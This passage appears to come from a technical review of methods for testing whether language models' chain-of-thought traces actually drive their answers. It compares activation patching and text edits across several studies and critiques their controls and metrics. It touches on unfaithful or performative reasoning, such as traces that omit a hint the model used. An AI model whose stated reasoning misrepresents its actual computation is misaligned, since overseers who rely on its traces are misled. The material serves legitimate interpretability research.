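Researchers have to choose what replaces a state, how to measure the output, how many layers to patch and what to use as a control. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied several of these choices on tasks where earlier work had located some of the computation. Their models had at most six billion parameters, their tasks had no reasoning traces, and they restored good states in a damaged run, the reverse of what the CoT Mediation Index does. Even so, their results show how sensitive patching scores are to these choices.

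Zhang and Nanda damaged runs either by adding random noise to the vectors of key tokens or by swapping in similar tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring the states in a group of middle layers was two to five times as large after noise as after a swap. Noise seems to have damaged more than the intended information. On sentences such as "John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads in GPT-2 small normally put 58 percent of their attention on Mary. After the names were swapped, the heads kept this pattern with the roles reversed, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, at 26 and 21 percent. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps, which give the model ordinary text to process. States from a prompt without a trace are less artificial than noise, but they are still out of place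 at the trace positions.

The result also depends on how the output is measured. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score, or logit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting point. Near certainty, log-probability barely changes even when the model grows much more confident. For unlikely answers, log-probability can change a lot when the probability barely does. A drop of 0.8 in log-probability can take an answer from 90 to 40 percent, or from one in a million to about one in two million, and only the first would matter to a user.

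Both guides prefer the logit difference, for example the logit of 647 minus the logit of 617. It ignores changes that raise or lower both logits equally, whereas the log-probability of 647 falls whether the model shifts probability to 617 or spreads it over many answers. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit of the competing answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and checking whether they agree.

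The choice between measuring probability and logit difference affected which tokens looked important in GPT-2 XL. When Zhang and Nanda used swapped tokens, the last token of the subject had 4.3 times as much effect as the middle ones on probability, and 1.2 times as much on logit difference.

They also compared patching several neighboring layers together with patching each one separately and adding the effects. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that of the summed patches. Several layers can together produce an effect that none produces alone, and a joint patch also stops the old information from getting through a neighboring layer. A layer-by-layer test of a trace may miss these effects. If a model reads the trace at layers 8 and 14, a patch after layer 10 blocks only the second reading. Overwriting the trace positions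 at all layers at once would block both readings but wouldn't show where they happen.

A control that patches random positions tests whether the location matters, but not whether the content of the copied states does. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a control for content, which patches the same positions with states from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains unrelated tokens. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) instead applies a random disturbance of equal size at the same position, in Qwen3-4B and two other models. It also checks the code by replacing a state with itself, which should change nothing. For a reasoning trace, the most useful comparison may be a patch from an equally long trace on another problem, which would keep the position and general form of the text but change what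 the steps state.

### Parallel routes to the same answer

Whatever the control or measure, a loss test can miss a source when another can replace it, as in the first invented example on mediation. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such a pair of sources to an OR gate, a circuit that switches on when either input is on. If the inputs are patched one at a time, putting bad states into a good run reveals neither, while putting good states into a bad run reveals both. The reverse is true of an AND gate, which needs both inputs. Networks can also compensate after a disturbance, which is called self-repair. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components restored about 70 percent of the lost effect.

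Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, looked for such parallel routes in the 32-layer model Llama-2 7B. They used puzzles about invented creatures so that the model could not recall the answers from training. In one, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses, Max is a lempus, and the model has to say whether Max is bright. Its reasoning trace includes the step "Max is a tumpus". The researchers divided each trace into ten small tasks, such as copying a statement from the question or combining two statements into a new one.

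For each task, the researchers identified the attention heads whose output pointed to the correct next word, then followed those heads' attention back through the network to see where the word came from. They traced all the routes together instead of switching any off, to avoid triggering backup components. Several heads, all at or after layer 16, wrote the same word at once. Some took it from the question, some from the reasoning trace written so far, and some from the worked examples earlier in the prompt, where the word had a different role.

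The model relied on the question when it copied a statement, but more heads collected the word from the trace when it combined two statements. Patching a single trace could therefore cause a large loss at one step and almost none at the next.

This is evidence that parallel routes exist, but it doesn't show that each could produce the answer alone. Attention to a word in the question is weaker evidence than a patch that isolates that route. Dutta and colleagues also studied only one kind of puzzle with a fixed format, and did not examine the role of the small networks that follow attention in each layer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, groups their study with others with similar findings and describes models that try a shortcut from the question while also following the written steps.

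## Patching that moves reasoning states into a run without reasoning

Copying reasoning states into a run that has no trace, the opposite of removing them, tests whether they are sufficient to improve the answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran this experiment on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, copying one hidden state at a time.

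The model runs twice on each question. In the source run, the instructions tell it to reason step by step. In the target run, they tell it to give only the final number, without steps. The experimenters copy the state at one token of the source run's reasoning trace, after one layer, and use it to replace the state at the last token of the target prompt, after the same layer. The model then writes up to 400 tokens, and the patch succeeds if the last number it writes is the right answer. The experimenters chose the last prompt token because, in a trial on 64 questions, patches there moved the model furthest from its original answer.

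They repeated this for every token of the trace and about half of the layers:

| | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a trace | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| Accuracy when told to answer directly | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Questions with at least one successful patch | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Average success of a patch, worst and best layer | 18.2 and 32.7 | 24.4 and 35.3 |

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single state from the trace can hold enough information to solve the problem.

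### Thousands of attempts per question

The 99.5 percent figure counts a question as a success if at least one of its patches works. Llama's traces on these questions average 172 tokens, so patching each token at 16 layers gives about 2,750 patches per question. If each patch had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, about 94 percent of questions would have at least one success. Patches on the same question are not independent, but the calculation shows that the figure can be high even if individual patches rarely work.

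The average success rates are more informative. Llama's are two to four times its accuracy when answering directly. Qwen's are only 5 to 16 points above its direct accuracy, so a typical patch helps Qwen modestly.

A patch might also succeed just because it disturbs the target run. To test this, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions on Llama and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same magnitude. With random vectors, 20.7 percent of the patches still produced the right answer. Success rose with the replacement's cosine similarity to the original state, reaching 67.0 percent at 0.5 and 82.5 percent at 0.75. Most successful patches therefore depend on what the copied state contains.

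The control left out patches that had failed, because noise could turn some of those into successes by chance. It therefore doesn't measure the share of questions that random vectors solve at least once, which is the figure to compare with the 99.5 percent. That share could be high, since a fifth of 65,000 patches is about 135 successes per question, though a few easy questions may account for many of them.

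### A stored solution or a switch into reasoning

Both runs contain the same question, so a correct answer could come from the copied state or from the question itself. Suppose a state from the trace for 204 + 443 is copied into a run that asks for the same sum directly, and the model answers 647. The state may have held that number, or it may have made the model start reasoning and work out 647 from the question. The random vectors cannot distinguish these explanations, because they would destroy a signal to start reasoning as well as a stored solution.

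What the model writes after the patch is better evidence. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted Llama's replies by type:

| Reply after the patch | Share for states from the first quarter of the trace (%) | Share for states from the last quarter (%) | Correct, all states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 21.9 | 9.8 | 62.5 |
| Mostly equations | 19.5 | 15.3 | 51.8 |
| One short step | 8.6 | 5.9 | 36.6 |
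| Only an answer | 32.9 | 48.6 | 10.8 |
| No answer, noise or nothing | 17.1 | 20.5 | 0 to 3.0 |

If the patch carried a stored solution, the model should be able to give the right number immediately. Patched replies that contain only an answer are right 10.8 percent of the time, barely more often than Llama's 8.7 percent without any patch. With most of the patches that work well, the model writes out the calculation despite the instruction not to.

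The position of the source token supports the same conclusion. States from the first quarter of the trace succeed more often than those from the last quarter (33.6 versus 22.0 percent for Llama, 36.0 versus 23.2 percent for Qwen), even though the model has calculated little that early in the trace. When the model could write at length, one fixed combination of relative position and layer in the first quarter recovered 71 to 80 percent of the questions, depending on the length limit. No single combination from the other quarters recovered more than 24 percent. The researchers picked this first-quarter combination after seeing the results, but it needs only one patch per question, so it is much stronger evidence of a real effect than the 99.5 percent figure.

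Patches taken from verbs succeed most often, in 41.8 percent of cases for Llama and 47.4 percent for Qwen. A state taken from a verb usually predicts more prose, which the model can continue into a solution. Patches taken from tokens that state the result of a calculation succeed in only 19.2 percent of cases for Llama and 11.9 percent for Qwen, even though intermediate results would be an obvious place to store progress toward the answer.

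A patch at the last layer can change only the next token. Since the experimenters always let the model pick its most probable token, the reply begins with whatever word came next in the trace, and the rest comes from the target run's own computation. Qwen's success rate is highest at this layer, at 35.3 percent. A text edit that puts the same word at the start of the reply should work just as well.

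Some results suggest that the patched states do more than switch reasoning on. When a state restarts full reasoning, the model reaches the right answer less often if the state came from a number than if it came from a verb. Mehrafarin and colleagues take this as a sign that the states carry different information, though a bare number may also be a worse place to begin an explanation. Under a limit of fewer than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter recover the most questions, after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer. Some of these states come from just before the model writes its final answer, so we would expect them to predict it.

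Mehrafarin and colleagues use the term "task-solving information" for both cases. They describe early states as carrying a reasoning-oriented signal that needs room to develop into a multi-step solution, and late states as closer to the answer. This description is compatible with most of the successful patches acting as a switch. But the claim that a solution is hidden in the states suggests something more specific than a switch, which the experiments do not establish.

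Patching a state from one question's run into another's would directly test whether the state holds a solution or switches the model into reasoning. The model should give the source question's answer in the first case and solve the target question in the second. Brauer and colleagues' experiment with filler dots showed that activations can carry a stored result from one question's run into another's. Whether states from a written trace can do the same for a GSM8K problem remains open.

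### Directions built with the answer key

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the experiment to 25 tasks, made up of GSM8K, StrategyQA and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They first patched every state of a question's trace into the direct run and labeled it "recovering" if the model then gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. From the average of the recovering states, $c_q^+$, and the average of the failed ones, $c_q^-$, they built a direction for each question $q$:

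$$d_q \propto c_q^+ - 0.5\,c_q^-$$

They then rotated the state at the last prompt token once, before the model wrote anything, so that it pointed along $d_q$ but kept its magnitude. They did this near the top of the network, after layer 29 in Llama and layer 25 in Qwen. To look for a direction that works for a whole task, they also averaged $d_q$ over its questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with Llama first and Qwen second:

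| | Direct | With a trace | Question's own direction | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 tasks | 46 / 52 | 69 / 77 | 85 / 86 | 46 / 50 |
| GSM8K | 9 / 20 | 85 / 90 | 86 / 83 | 32 / 44 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 / 2 | 66 / 89 | 82 / 74 | 48 / 44 |
| Boolean expressions | 58 / 72 | 84 / 95 | 100 / 100 | 54 / 54 |

With the question's own direction, the models also wrote an average of only 19 tokens, compared with 197 and 245 with a trace. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that models can reach this accuracy with less text than a trace uses.

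The comparison with ordinary reasoning is uneven because each direction is made using the correct answer. In the Boolean task, where the answer is true or false, if the correct answer is "true", the recovering states are by definition the ones that make the model output "true", and their average will probably do the same. A direction chosen this way can produce the correct answer every time even if the model has no information about which answer is correct. This selection could also explain part of why these directions recovered 64 and 70 percent of the questions that each model had got wrong both with and without a trace.

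The experiment shows that, for most questions, the model can give the right answer in few tokens from some state near the top of the network, but not that it can find that state without help. Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge this, describing the directions as a way to learn what the direct run can reach. When they tried to predict a question's direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of answering directly. The method does not yet save computation, because building a direction requires generating the trace and testing its states one by one.

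The task averages are evidence about what the patches transfer. An average over hundreds of problems with different answers cannot contain the solution to each one. Patching in the averages gave no overall gain across the 25 tasks, as one would expect if most of the benefit came from information specific to each problem, including the answer that the labels select for. But it raised accuracy by more than 20 points on GSM8K and by more than 40 on multistep arithmetic. Models need to write out steps on these tasks and nearly always fail when they answer immediately. A shared direction that starts them calculating would produce this pattern.

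Another result suggests that recovering states share something beyond the answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes to tell recovering states from failed ones. When trained and tested on the same task, the probes averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. When tested on a different task, they averaged 0.66 and 0.63, and scored above chance in 587 of 600 task pairs for each model. Transfer was weakest between arithmetic and the other kinds of task, so there may be more than one shared property.

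### Moving features instead of whole states

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information, so copying all of it makes it hard to tell which part had the effect. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) moved smaller pieces. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They swapped between 2 and 128 features from a run with a reasoning prompt into a run with only the question, rebuilt the state from the edited features, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct GSM8K answer.

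In Pythia-2.8B, swapping in two features raised the answer's log-probability by about 2.5 or 3.2, depending on the size of the dictionary. An increase of 2.5 makes the answer about twelve times as likely. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model from the same family, the swaps had no reliable benefit and often made the answer less likely. Two models are limited evidence for the clear scale threshold that Chen and colleagues see. They also made the swap at layer 2 in both models, which is a third of the way through the small one but near the start of the 32-layer one.

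The researchers take the states from the last token of the reasoning prompt, which shows three worked examples before the question. The model has not yet written any reasoning at that point, so the experiment tests how the examples affect its processing of the question. Any benefit must come from preparation for the task, since there are no steps yet whose results the states could store.

A more serious problem is that in Pythia-2.8B, the control's randomly chosen features often helped more than those that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But in a sparse dictionary most features are inactive in any given state, so a few drawn at random from thousands should usually change very little. Rebuilding the state from the dictionary may itself raise the answer's probability, whichever features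 the researchers swap. They also trained a separate dictionary for each prompt, so if the swap matched features by number, it would have exchanged unrelated ones. Rebuilding the state without swapping any features would help show how much of the gain comes from the rebuilding itself.

### Moving the outputs of attention heads

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short math word problems, each after one example that either showed its reasoning or stated only an answer (the direct run). For each token in the reasoning trace, they copied one attention head's output into the direct run, at the point just after "The answer is". Patching single heads did not shift the output meaningfully, so they grouped the tokens by part of speech, took the three most effective heads for each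 group, and patched them all at once.

Their main measure is the difference between the model's prediction for the first token of the answer and its prediction after real reasoning. It ranges from zero, when the two are identical, to about 0.69. The joint patch reduced this difference from 0.39 to 0.24 on average. Because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same problem, part of that improvement could come from selection. As a control, they put random activations into every head, again kept the heads with the best effect, and patched those together. This did not reproduce the improvement, so selecting heads and disturbing their activations probably do not explain it on their own.

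Dura and colleagues also patched in activations from a different, randomly chosen problem, a comparison missing from the GSM8K experiments. The effect was weaker but did not disappear. Activations from another problem cannot supply this problem's answer, so some of what the patch transfers is general, though it may have little to do with reasoning. The two kinds of example could lead the model to predict answers in slightly different forms, and a patch that transfers only the form would also bring the predictions closer.

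To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero while the model reasoned. Accuracy fell from 65.6 percent to zero. It fell to 37.5 percent when they switched off randomly chosen heads, and to 12.5 percent when they switched off the heads from the random-activation control. The difference between zero and 12.5 percent is four problems out of 32. When the model answered without reasoning, switching off the control heads lowered accuracy further than switching off the heads being tested, to 6.3 percent against 12.5. Dura and colleagues acknowledge that their control may pick out heads sensitive to any disturbance, and they do not claim to have isolated a circuit for reasoning alone.

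### Right answers from wrong traces

In Llama's GSM8K runs, 211 traces ended in a wrong answer. For all but six of these questions, at least one state from the wrong trace produced the right answer when patched into the direct run. A smaller share of patches succeeded than with correct traces, averaging 12.6 percent per question with a median of 8.1 percent.

Only a patch can take the state that the model computed at a token of the wrong trace and use it where the wrong words are absent. Text edits can't do this, because a wrong step left in the trace stays in the context for everything the model writes next, and correcting or deleting the step gives the model different text.

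In one example, a plane flies 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the model has to find how many additional hours it needs to fly another 2,000 miles. In its trace, the model correctly divides 2,000 miles by 400 mph to get 5 hours, but then subtracts the first 3 hours and answers 2. Mehrafarin and colleagues took the state at the word "Rate", early in the trace, and patched it into the direct run after layer 19. The model calculated the speed and the time again and stopped at 5.

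This state comes from before the mistake, so it is not surprising that it can lead to a correct solution. If states from after the first mistake also led to correct solutions, that would be stronger evidence that they still contained the right answer. In one of the ten recoveries that the researchers print, the model gives only the answer. In the other nine, it also writes out at least one new calculation, so these look more like second attempts at the problem than answers the model had already found and failed to write down. Resampling the same traces from the beginning would show how often a second attempt succeeds without a patch.

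## Both tests on the same problems

Most studies use either text edits or patches, and their tasks and models differ, so a difference between their results could have many causes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane applied both methods to the same reasoning steps and scored them by the same rule. Edits changed the answer more often than patches did, and the researchers concluded that text-based tests overstate how much answers depend on stated steps.

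### One puzzle, tested twice

Their puzzles are chains of lookups among invented names. Each prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", some of them irrelevant, and asks where a chain of two to six relations leads. Here is a made-up example with three relations:

> The mentor of Dalvo is Grunkum. The rival of Grunkum is Pesk. The guard of Pesk is Tolmi. The rival of Fenba is Orvid. The guard of Orvid is Lusk.

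When asked for the guard of the rival of the mentor of Dalvo, the model should write "Step 1: Grunkum", "Step 2: Pesk", "Step 3: Tolmi" and "Answer: Tolmi".

To test the first step, the experimenters also run a version of the prompt in which Dalvo's mentor is Fenba. The chain then leads through Orvid to Lusk, so Lusk is the counterfactual answer. The original prompt also contains the facts about Fenba and Orvid, so the model can reach Lusk from that prompt if it takes Fenba as the result of step 1.

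For the patch, they save the hidden states at "Fenba" after a chosen layer and write them over the states at "Grunkum" in the original run, leaving the text unchanged. For the edit, they replace "Grunkum" with "Fenba" in the text. In both cases the model continues from the end of step 1, always choosing its most probable next token. An answer of Lusk counts as a flip, Tolmi as no change, and anything else as a disruption.

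Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane wrote 250 puzzles, 50 of each length, and 1,000 counterfactuals, one for every step. For each model, they kept only the puzzles it solved in exactly the requested format. Qwen3-4B solved 224 of the 250, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved 120.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Counterfactual answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Text edit of the step | 88.2 |
| Patch of the step after layer 4 | 78.3 |
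| Patch of the step after layer 8 | 76.9 |
| The same states at a random position outside the steps | 11.3 |
| Patch of the underlying fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0 |

They use layer 8 for their main result. The random-position figure is high for a control, since a model is unlikely to produce one particular invented name by accident. The copied states apparently encode the name and can sometimes redirect the answer even when inserted elsewhere in the text.

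Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the effect of patching the underlying fact as the maximum effect patching can achieve, and they say patching at the step reaches about 96 percent of it. But the published rates give 93 percent at layer 8 and 94 percent at layer 4.

The effect disappears by layer 20 of 36 in the larger model and between layers 12 and 16 of 28 in the smaller one. By then, information about the name has presumably moved to later token positions.

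For Qwen3-1.7B, the patch rate was 54.8 percent at the best middle layer and the edit rate was 67.6 percent. The two rates differ by 12.8 points, but the researchers report a gap of 9.9 points, perhaps because they calculated it only on steps that both tests covered.

### The four possible outcomes

The comparison covers 851 steps in Qwen3-4B. On 111 of them only the edit produced the counterfactual answer, and on 14 only the patch did. The other two counts in the table below follow from the published rates. The patch succeeded on 76.9 percent of the steps, or 654, and subtracting the 14 leaves 640 on which both tests succeeded.

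| Outcome | Steps | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Both flip | 640 | The model uses the name at this position, whether it comes from the text or from a copied state |
| Edit only | 111 | The model follows the name only when it is visible in the text, or the patch did not fully replace the old name |
| Patch only | 14 | The model rejected the edited text because it contradicts the prompt, or the patch carried more than the step |
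| Neither | 86 | The model worked from the prompt, or it accepted the new name and then made a mistake |

The steps on which the tests agree cancel out of the gap between them:

$$\frac{640+111}{851} - \frac{640+14}{851} = \frac{97}{851} \approx 0.114$$

If the two tests were equally likely to succeed, the 125 steps on which they disagree should split about evenly. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane calculate that the observed split of 111 to 14 would then have a probability below $10^{-15}$. Their calculation treats steps from the same puzzle as independent, so it somewhat overstates the certainty, but chance is still not a plausible explanation. The calculation doesn't show which test is closer to the truth.

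### Short and long chains

In Qwen3-4B, the patch rate stays between 75 and 79 percent at every chain length, while the gap between the edit rate and the patch rate shrinks from 20.2 points at two steps to 6.6 at six. The edit rate must therefore fall from at least 95 percent to at most 86 percent. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that edits overstate faithfulness most on easy problems, where people are most inclined to trust a fluent trace.

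The pattern might instead come from the last step of each chain, which already names the answer, so the model only has to copy it. Last steps make up half of the steps in two-step puzzles but only a sixth in six-step ones. If edits beat patches by 40 points on last steps and by nothing elsewhere, the gaps would be 20 and 6.7 points, very close to the reported ones. A patch could also plausibly fail on last steps because copying depends on the exact tokens of the name, and the old tokens are still available in the lower layers. Two matching numbers are weak evidence, but this explanation could be tested directly with separate rates for each step position, which the researchers do not report.

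In Qwen3-1.7B, the patch rate falls from 68.4 percent at two steps to 29.7 percent at six. The researchers interpret this as stated reasoning turning into mere narration as problems get harder. But the edit rate is only 9 to 19 points above the patch rate across the range, so it also falls, to at most 49 percent at six steps. After either intervention, the model has to follow an unfamiliar chain to its end without a mistake, and it failed more than half of the original puzzles. Many of the missing flips may be ordinary errors in later lookups.

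### Whether edit scores are upper bounds

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane advise treating text-edit scores as upper bounds on causal faithfulness. They argue that when an edit changes a model's answer, the model may only be rereading a transcript that the edit made inconsistent.

However, rereading is also how a trace normally affects an answer. The edit changes only one name, so it can affect the answer only through the states at that position and whatever the model computes from them. The model therefore did use the edited position on the 111 edit-only steps. The edit would overstate faithfulness only if the model used this position after an edit but not in the undisturbed run. That is possible, but the gap between the two rates does not show it, because the patch could also have missed steps that the model uses.

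One likely cause of such misses is that later tokens can still read "Grunkum" in layers 1 to 8. Moving the patch down to layer 4 raised the flip rate by only 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Reading in layers 5 to 8 therefore explains little of the gap, but reading in layers 1 to 4 could still explain much of it.

The other likely cause is that the experimenters align names with different numbers of tokens at their last tokens. Suppose "Grunkum" has the tokens "Gr", "unk" and "um", while "Fenba" has "Fen" and "ba". Patching "Fenba" into "Grunkum" replaces the activations at "unk" and "um" but leaves those at "Gr" in place. Patching "Grunkum" into "Fenba" leaves out the activations from "Gr". A text edit avoids both problems because it replaces the whole name.

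Patching the vectors that enter layer 1 could largely separate these causes. When the names have equal length, this patch amounts to a text edit. If it scored about 88 percent with the existing alignment, the gap would have to come from the lowest layers. If it stayed near 78 percent, alignment would be the likely cause, and the researchers could check by repeating the test with names of equal length.

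The ceiling for patching also suggests that patches miss some steps that matter. Qwen3-4B can know an invented fact only by reading it in the prompt, yet patching that fact failed to produce the counterfactual answer 17 percent of the time. Mistakes in later steps may explain some of these failures, but the model also has to complete the chain after an edit to the stated step, and those edits failed only 12 percent of the time.

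The patch rate could also be too high. The source run for the example ends in Lusk, the target answer, so the patch could transfer that answer along with the step, as with the stored total in the addition example.

Even if the patch rate were exactly right, the advice would not hold for tasks where models repair altered steps, because repairs lower the edit score. GPT-4 made such repairs in Paul and colleagues' math problems. The lookup format leaves little room for written corrections, because the model is allowed to write only a name at each step. In Kang and colleagues' work on addition, the two kinds of test disagreed in the opposite direction.

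### Qwen3-4B with a score of zero

The same model received a CoT Mediation Index of 0.0000 in *Bypassing the Rationale*, the lowest of the eleven models tested. Taken at face value, one patching study found that Qwen3-4B makes no use of its trace and another found that it uses about three-quarters of its stated steps. But the two experiments have little in common beyond the model:

| | Mediation Index | Lookup puzzles |
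|---|---|---|
| Problems | 20 yes/no questions about the real world | 224 chains of invented names |
| Reasoning text | Facts, subquestions and evidence from the dataset | The model's own steps |
| Source run | The same question without reasoning | The same puzzle with one fact changed |
| Overwritten states | Trace tokens, matched by position in the prompt | One name, matched to another name |
| Measure | Drop in the log-probability of a fixed answer, relative to a control | Share of answers that become one specific name |

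Differences between the tasks could by themselves produce very different results. A model may be able to answer a yes/no question without the supplied facts, in which case removing them would barely affect its accuracy. But it can only get the name of Dalvo's mentor from the prompt, and it can easily retrieve that name later from its own "Step 1: Grunkum".

The replacement states also matter. The Mediation Index measures a loss, while the state at "Fenba" supplies an alternative that leads to a different answer. A model can show a small loss and a large gain, as in the invented example with four probabilities.

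The zero also looks odd as a measurement, because none of the 720 values (36 layers for each of 20 prompts) was above zero. If the model ignored the trace and both patches caused only random drops in probability, the trace patch should sometimes have caused a larger drop than the control. The researchers set the index to zero when the two drops total less than 0.0001, so one possibility is that neither patch measurably affected the answer, which the prompt already contained. The other is that the control consistently caused the larger drop. Neither would be good evidence that the model bypassed its reasoning.

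Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could still change most answers with a patch after layer 8, so reading of the trace at lower layers is unlikely to explain zeros at every layer. Applying the Mediation Index to the lookup puzzles would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

### Testing the tests against a known cause

To decide which of two tests is right, researchers need cases where they already know why the model gave its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create such cases by changing what a model believes. One version of the model is told that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first version but not for the second.

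A good faithfulness test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The table shows how often each of the four edits from Lanham and colleagues did this, with Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Edit | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
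| Filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases, but only five were statistically significant. Filler did well on fact checking with Qwen but much worse than chance with Gemma, where it usually favored the unfaithful explanation.

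These scores use changes in the model's answer probabilities. When Zaman and Srivastava instead recorded only whether the answer changed, filler's score for Qwen on fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Both explanations usually get the same result on that test, and a tie counts as a failure. Flip-to-target scoring also records only yes or no, so it may hide smaller effects.

The benchmark also has problems. The researchers checked whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation, and on the analogy task this happened less than half the time. The models may not have acquired the new beliefs on that task, which would make its scores hard to interpret. The benchmark scores a test on whether it identifies the true reason for an answer, while the four edits measure whether the answer depends on the text. A model that has just been told Rihanna's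 profession can answer "no" without any explanation, so even a perfect test of dependence might not distinguish the two explanations.

Zaman and Srivastava did not include a patching test, but their approach could help settle the dispute over the lookup puzzles. Someone would need to train one model to use its written steps and another to ignore them, then apply both an edit and a patch to each.

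In their later work on hints, Zaman and Srivastava compared tests on traces that had failed because they did not mention a hint. For Llama-3.2-3B with the professor's hint, roughly 20 to 40 percent of these traces counted as faithful under the filler test. They also changed the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step, then had it answer without a trace. In at least half of the traces they could examine, there was a step that changed this answer when unlearned. This unlearning test is lenient because a trace passes if it has just one such step, and it measures whether the answer depends on knowledge in the weights rather than on the written text.

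### Similar patterns inside the model

Patching can also produce a faithfulness score without testing whether the explanation affects the answer. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) used patching to test whether the same hidden states support a model's answer and its explanation. The model wrote each explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have caused the answer.

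They first replace key words in the question so that the answer should change. They then restore the original states one position and layer at a time, and record how much each restoration raises the probability of the original answer. This gives a grid of effects, $C_a$. Repeating the procedure for the words of the explanation gives a second grid, $C_e$, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two:

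$$\text{Causal Faithfulness} = \cos(C_e, C_a)$$

Yeo and colleagues compared the patching score with CC-SHAP, an earlier score that also measures whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same input, but does so by removing input words in many combinations. On a task about sentences that violate common sense, the base version of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.82 on CC-SHAP and −0.06 on the patching score. Across this task and one on commonsense questions, the patching score was higher for the chat version than for the base version in all six comparisons. CC-SHAP was higher for the chat version in four comparisons and lower in the other two, both of which used the 27-billion-parameter model. The prompts also differed, with three worked examples for the base models and none for the chat models.

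To support their method, Yeo and colleagues report that patching ranked the replaced words above the rest of the input in nearly 95 percent of cases, far more often than CC-SHAP's method did. This comparison favors patching by design. Restoring the original states at the replaced words in the lowest layers almost undoes the replacement, so those words are bound to score high.

Even a high similarity between the grids would not prove that the explanation gives the real reason, because two outputs can depend on the same words in the question while the model uses those words differently for each. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) goes further by identifying features that are active both in the reasoning and when the model predicts its answer, removing these shared features from the prediction, and measuring how much less likely the answer becomes. This tests whether the shared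 concepts matter to the answer, but the model may still not get them from the trace.

### Two measures of when the model decides

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.048 between two faithfulness measures across 56 combinations of model and task. Neither measure involves an intervention, so this is not another disagreement between text edits and patches.

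Both measures use the model's hidden states, which the researchers convert into word probabilities after each step in a trace. They consider the model committed once the correct answer has a probability above 0.3. The first measure is the share of steps at which commitment matches the text, meaning that the model has both committed to the answer and written it, or has done neither. The second is the share of problems on which the model is committed by the middle of the trace.

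There is no strong reason to expect the two measures to correlate. A model that reaches its answer early and writes it immediately scores high on both, but one that reaches its answer late and then writes it scores high on the first and low on the second. Li and colleagues also conclude that the measures capture different information.

Their text edits are more relevant, because they test whether the internal readout predicts which steps matter. The researchers picked steps at which the model was already committed and the readout barely changed, then replaced each with text of equal length from another problem. Across 1,733 problems, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing a random one by 2.1. Here the hidden-state measurement and the text edits broadly agree, although all the effects are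 small. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of formal logic problems, where replacing the steps predicted not to matter lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

Li and colleagues also cut traces short at these steps and found accuracy 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. They take this as further evidence that the steps are padding. But they chose the step at which the correct answer was most probable, so a model forced to answer at that step should do well even if the step had helped it reach the answer. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points, and it disappeared on competition math and graduate-level science questions.

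## When the intervention changes how the model computes

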